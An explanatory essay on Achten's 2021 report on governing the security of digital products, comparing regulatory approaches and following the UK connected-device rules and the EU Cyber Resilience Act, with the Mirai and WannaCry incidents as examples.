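The attack on state B's hospitals would have been harder if their software had contained fewer flaws. Governments can also reduce cyber harm by setting rules for the companies that make digital products. In *Governance Approaches to the Security of Digital Products* (24 November 2021), Achten compared how several governments were doing this. She left open whether a single set of rules could work for every kind of product, and the United Kingdom and the European Union have since answered it differently.

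### The Geneva Dialogue and the interviews

The Swiss foreign ministry commissioned the report to support the Geneva Dialogue, which the Swiss government had started in 2018 after the 2017 GGE round failed. The ministry runs the forum with DiploFoundation, a nonprofit that trains diplomats. According to the transcript of a 2020 Internet Governance Forum session, the Dialogue's partners included Cisco, Kaspersky, Siemens and the bank UBS, and CSS took part as an observer. The Dialogue has concentrated on digital products since 2020.

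Achten discussed the report's scope with the ministry and DiploFoundation throughout. This is normal for commissioned research, but it probably helps explain why she gives so much space to conflicting national rules, a concern the Dialogue's companies had raised.

Achten read laws, policies and guidelines and interviewed officials from Australia, Germany, Israel, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission, including some from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. She tried to reach officials in Russia and China through academic, diplomatic and industry channels, but failed. She suggested that officials there might see the role of academics and think tanks differently, or might not use the term "digital products".

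The interviews therefore cover countries that mostly exchange ideas already. China's absence is the more serious gap because its factories make many of the connected devices that other governments want to regulate.

### Mirai and WannaCry

Governments already had two sets of rules on security. Data protection law covers personal data and usually gives individuals rights over it. Critical infrastructure protection covers the security practices of organisations whose failure would threaten the whole country, such as hospitals and power companies. Product security, as Achten describes it, is about flaws in the product itself, from its design to the end of its life. She uses two incidents to show why governments came to see it as a separate field.

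In 2016 the Mirai malware took over connected devices protected only by a common default password. An attacker then used the devices to send a flood of traffic to Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and other sites went down for a time.

The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 infected computers in more than 150 countries, including computers at the UK's National Health Service. In Achten's account, it exploited a flaw in Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft no longer supported but an estimated 100 million people still used. Microsoft released an emergency update, but the infection spread anyway. This account is somewhat simplified, since the flaw also affected versions of Windows that Microsoft still supported. An update for those versions already existed, but users of the infected machines had not installed it.

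Neither incident was about personal data, and many of the victims were ordinary businesses outside critical infrastructure. Stricter security rules for Dyn would not have changed the passwords on other people's devices. Mirai also shows why governments can't rely on customers to demand better products. Most owners of the infected devices did not suffer from the attack, so they had little reason to pay more for secure ones.

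The fields overlap. A cloud service, for example, can be both a digital product and critical infrastructure. But a hospital usually operates in one country, while a company may sell the same device in fifty, so Achten expects conflicting national rules to do more economic damage when they apply to products.

### Legal certainty or flexibility

Achten suggests comparing product security rules by how far they favour legal certainty or operational flexibility. A company knows exactly what it has to do when rules favour certainty, whereas more flexible rules let its engineers choose the best protection but leave its lawyers unsure whether a regulator will agree. Debates are often about whether rules should be mandatory or voluntary. Supporters of mandatory rules think companies will not do enough without them, while opponents think such rules encourage box-ticking and get in the way of trade.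 Achten considers this the wrong comparison because most of the jurisdictions she studied used a mixture of the two.

She places three legal concepts on this scale. A home camera that sends video to its owner's phone shows how they differ.

**Minimum baseline requirements** are basic functions that an inspector can check easily. Achten lists three for consumer devices: no default passwords, a procedure for reporting vulnerabilities, and security updates throughout the product's life. They are the first three of 13 measures in the European standard ETSI EN 303 645. An inspector could check the first two by comparing the passwords on two cameras and looking on the company's website for a way to report flaws. The update requirement is harder to check than she suggests, since nobody can tell on the day of sale whether the company will still send updates in six years. A camera could also meet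 all three requirements and still send its video unencrypted.

**Objective-oriented requirements** specify a result but not the method. The company would have to keep the video confidential, but it could choose how to encrypt it. It could also move to longer encryption keys as computers became faster, without waiting for a new law. The disadvantage is that if a stranger intercepted the video and the regulator imposed a fine, a court might have to decide whether the encryption had been good enough.

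**Security-by-design** means that a company considers threats from the start of development and deals with vulnerabilities for as long as the product is in use. The camera's engineers might ask, before writing any code, whether the video needs to leave the house. Security-by-design is difficult to see in the finished camera, so an inspector would have to look at how the company developed it. Singapore's labelling scheme requires security-by-design at its second level, where companies assess themselves. Officials there told Achten they had advised one company to withdraw its application because its practices were not good enough. They hoped developers would learn from the process and improve the next version.

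This scale is a better guide to what a rule demands of a company than the word "mandatory". But whether a rule is mandatory still matters a great deal in a case like Mirai, because even a precise voluntary rule does little about a company whose customers don't care about security. In an annex on consumer devices, Achten names two main ways to deal with uncertified products. Governments can make companies liable for harm that reasonable security would have prevented. They can also require a minimum level of security for everything on sale.

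### Why companies might welcome a mandatory rule

A mandatory rule costs a company little if the company already does what the rule requires, so, as Achten points out, a basic requirement can be less intrusive than it sounds. BSI (2024), the British standards body, later made a similar observation about the UK rules. It said that only the password requirement directly affected product design and that, in its experience, most products already met that requirement.

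Achten gives the same explanation for why some industry representatives supported mandatory baselines. The standards under discussion were often lower than what big companies already did, so those companies would have had little to change. Most of the cost would have fallen on competitors that had spent less on security.

Her evidence for industry support is fairly thin, and part of it comes from a single interview, according to a footnote. She also cites a UK consultation in which respondents preferred mandatory baselines to voluntary ones, while the government worried about the cost and commissioned two studies. Participants were less keen on mandatory rules at a Dialogue event on 29 September 2021, where she presented her preliminary findings. The organisers' summary, Geneva Dialogue's *Security of digital products and the regulatory environment* (2021), records general agreement that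 voluntary approaches should dominate, with mandatory measures where necessary. Companies probably accept mandatory rules when the requirements are low and similar everywhere, which is much more limited than supporting regulation in general.

### Should the same rules apply to every product?

A horizontal requirement applies to all types of digital product, but in 2021 most of the detailed rules each applied to a single technology, such as cloud computing, or a single use, such as smart electricity meters. Achten found that governments used the term "digital products" in broad policy documents but generally avoided it in texts that might become binding.

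Industry groups in particular favoured horizontal requirements. If every regulator writes separate rules for each technology, companies spend more on compliance without necessarily making products safer. Products also depend on one another. A home camera runs software and may store its video in the cloud, so three sets of rules could apply to it. DigitalEurope, a trade association, argued that connected products already shared 70% of baseline requirements.

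Achten cites an OECD finding that security gaps can vary significantly between types of product. Even when products share a problem, they may need different solutions. One popular idea is the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components so that customers can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them, but US officials had found it difficult to apply to cloud services.

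Achten saw good arguments on both sides and suggested that a combination might work, with general principles for all products and more precise requirements for particular technologies. This is sensible, though it postpones the hard task of deciding what belongs in the general principles. According to Digital Watch, she was still asking at the Internet Governance Forum in December 2021 whether policies could apply to all types of product.

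How governments can make digital products more secure also depends on what people count as a digital product. Industry tended to include AI and 5G, while many of the officials thought first of consumer devices. Achten found that policy on the security of AI systems was less mature than policy on consumer devices, and expected more work on it. She wrote in 2021, before the EU's AI Act set cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Her remark covers only part of what AI principles call safety and security.

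### Standards, certification and labels

Governments mainly use three tools to put security requirements into practice. A standard sets out what a secure product should do, certification checks whether a product meets the standard, and a label shows buyers that the product has been checked. Achten found that countries cooperated most on standards. Governments relied on bilateral agreements to accept each other's certification results. Labels were mostly domestic, partly because language and consumer expectations differ between countries.

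Labels describe a product on the day of the assessment, so a camera that was secure in March may have a known flaw by June. Achten mentions "dynamic labels" as a possible solution, such as a QR code that leads to current information. Completed studies suggested that labels influence buyers, but participants at the September event warned that people might mistake a high rating for perfect protection.

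Countries have since moved towards recognising each other's labels. Achten wrote that labels usually stay domestic, though Singapore and Finland had already agreed to recognise each other's by the time she published her report. The UK signed an agreement with Singapore in October 2025 and planned another with Japan, as the minister Kanishka Narayan explained in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025). A camera with a valid label from Singapore's scheme, or the basic label from Japan's, now counts as meeting the UK's security requirements. All three countries base their requirements on the same ETSI standard, which makes recognition much easier.

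### The UK's three rules

The UK published a voluntary code with 13 principles for consumer devices in 2018. It later made the first three law, with effect from 29 April 2024, according to the UK government's *Regulations*. These rules cover the same three subjects as Achten's baseline requirements. Officials were already preparing the legislation when she interviewed them, and there is no evidence that her report influenced the UK law or the later EU law.

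The UK government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023) regulations require each camera to have its own password or let the user set one. They ban passwords that follow a series, such as "password1" and "password2". The company must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when the person reporting one will get a reply.

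The third rule is weaker than the one Achten describes. She lists security updates for the product's entire life, while the UK government only requires companies to publish the minimum period for which they will provide updates, with an end date. Companies may not shorten this period once they have published it, but the regulations don't set a minimum length. A publication rule is easier to enforce, since an inspector can check the date on a website. But a company could comply by stating clearly that it will support a camera for one year.

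The password rule addresses the weakness that Mirai exploited. The regime does much less to prevent attacks like WannaCry, because it excludes desktop and laptop computers. It also excludes medical devices and, since February 2025, most vehicles. The government has been working on the security of business devices outside the regime and proposed a code of practice for them, according to techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026).

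The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules. In 2025–26, it assessed more than 100 products and checked more than 200 companies' policies on reporting vulnerabilities, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. Officials have begun an interim review of the regime. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) announced a meeting with businesses on 14 August 2026, whose topics included how the UK should respond to the EU's new law.

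### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Achten expected mandatory requirements in Europe to come from the EU, because a member state that acted alone would probably violate the rules of the single market. The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) fits this expectation and bars member states from adding their own security requirements for products on sale. Its preamble calls for "objective-oriented and technology-neutral" requirements that apply horizontally, which is close to Achten's vocabulary.

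The Act covers hardware and software. A company must design its products for a level of security appropriate to the risks, which amounts to security-by-design. It must protect the confidentiality of data, for example with state-of-the-art encryption, and draw up a software bill of materials. It must also limit the harm a product could do to other devices and networks. That requirement suits a case like Mirai, where the main victims were not the devices' owners.

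The requirements vary by product. The European Union lists security cameras, baby monitors, operating systems and routers among the "important" products that need a stricter assessment. A camera maker's own cloud service falls under the Act if the camera needs it to perform one of its functions, while independent cloud services fall under a different law. More detailed standards for particular products are due. The EU has chosen something like the combination that Achten suggested.

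Roberts (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of National and Regional Product Cybersecurity Frameworks*, compared rules in eight jurisdictions and found that the Act had the broadest scope of all. The differences from the UK regime are large:

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Consumer devices that connect to a network, with exceptions | Most hardware and software on the market |
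| Main approach | Three baseline rules | Objective-oriented requirements |
| Security updates | Publish how long they will last | Provide them, normally for at least five years |
| Flaws that attackers are exploiting | No duty to tell the authorities | First report within 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | £10 million or 4% of turnover | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| Start date | 29 April 2024 | Reporting: 11 September 2026; most other duties: 11 December 2027 |

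The reporting duty is now in force, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. It covers severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, it also applies to products that were on the market before the Act, even if the company no longer supports them. The design requirements generally don't apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless the company substantially modifies them later. So if attackers exploit a flaw in a camera bought this month, the manufacturer has to report it once it finds out, but the camera itself may legally fall short of the design requirements.

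Companies will also have little time to apply some of the technical guidance. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* schedules the first standards for the third quarter of 2026 and more for 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full.

Neither regime would fully prevent another attack like WannaCry. The EU's rules cover operating systems, but a company's duty to fix flaws ends with the support period, and people may keep using the software for years afterward.

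### Fragmentation and effects

Achten worried that national rules would diverge. By 2026 they had become more similar in substance but still differed in detail. Roberts found growing agreement on basic security outcomes, and several countries use the ETSI standard. Australia now has mandatory rules for consumer devices, while Japan relies on a voluntary label. The United States adopted rules for a voluntary label in March 2024 but had not launched it two years later.

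Reporting deadlines, for example, still differ. The EU and Canada have set a 24-hour deadline for a first report of an incident, although Canada's rules had no start date. Proposed US rules for government suppliers allow only eight hours. A company could probably meet any of these deadlines, but it has to work out which one applies while it is still dealing with an attack. Neither Achten's interviews nor Roberts's eight jurisdictions include China or Russia.

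It is harder to tell whether the rules make products safer. One official told Achten that their agency struggled to measure whether a particular legal requirement improved security. The best available figures come from the security company Copper Horse, which surveys each year how many makers of consumer devices have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, one of the three baseline requirements.

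In November 2021, the month of Achten's report, 21.6% of consumer IoT manufacturers offered a way to report a flaw, according to The Internet of All Things. The share had reached 35.59% in the 2024 survey, Rowe reports in *Consumer IoT product vulnerability disclosure*. The head of the IoT Security Foundation, which published the survey, thought the result reflected the new UK rules. The latest edition, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* by Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), found that more than half of manufacturers still offered no way to report a flaw in 2025, according to IoT Insider's *Security in IoT*.

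The UK rules probably contributed to the increase, but the figures can't show by how much. IoT Insider reports that the share was 46.5% among European manufacturers and 45.2% among North American ones. If European law were the main cause, one might expect a bigger difference. But an American company that sells cameras in Britain has to follow British rules, so the effect could easily spread to North America. Copper Horse predicts that without regulation most manufacturers might not get there until around 2040.

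A reporting policy is also only a start, since the company still has to fix the flaw. The EU now requires companies to tell the authorities when attackers exploit their products, which could eventually provide better evidence. But Roberts expects several companies in a supply chain to report the same flaw, which would make the problem look larger than it is in the early numbers.
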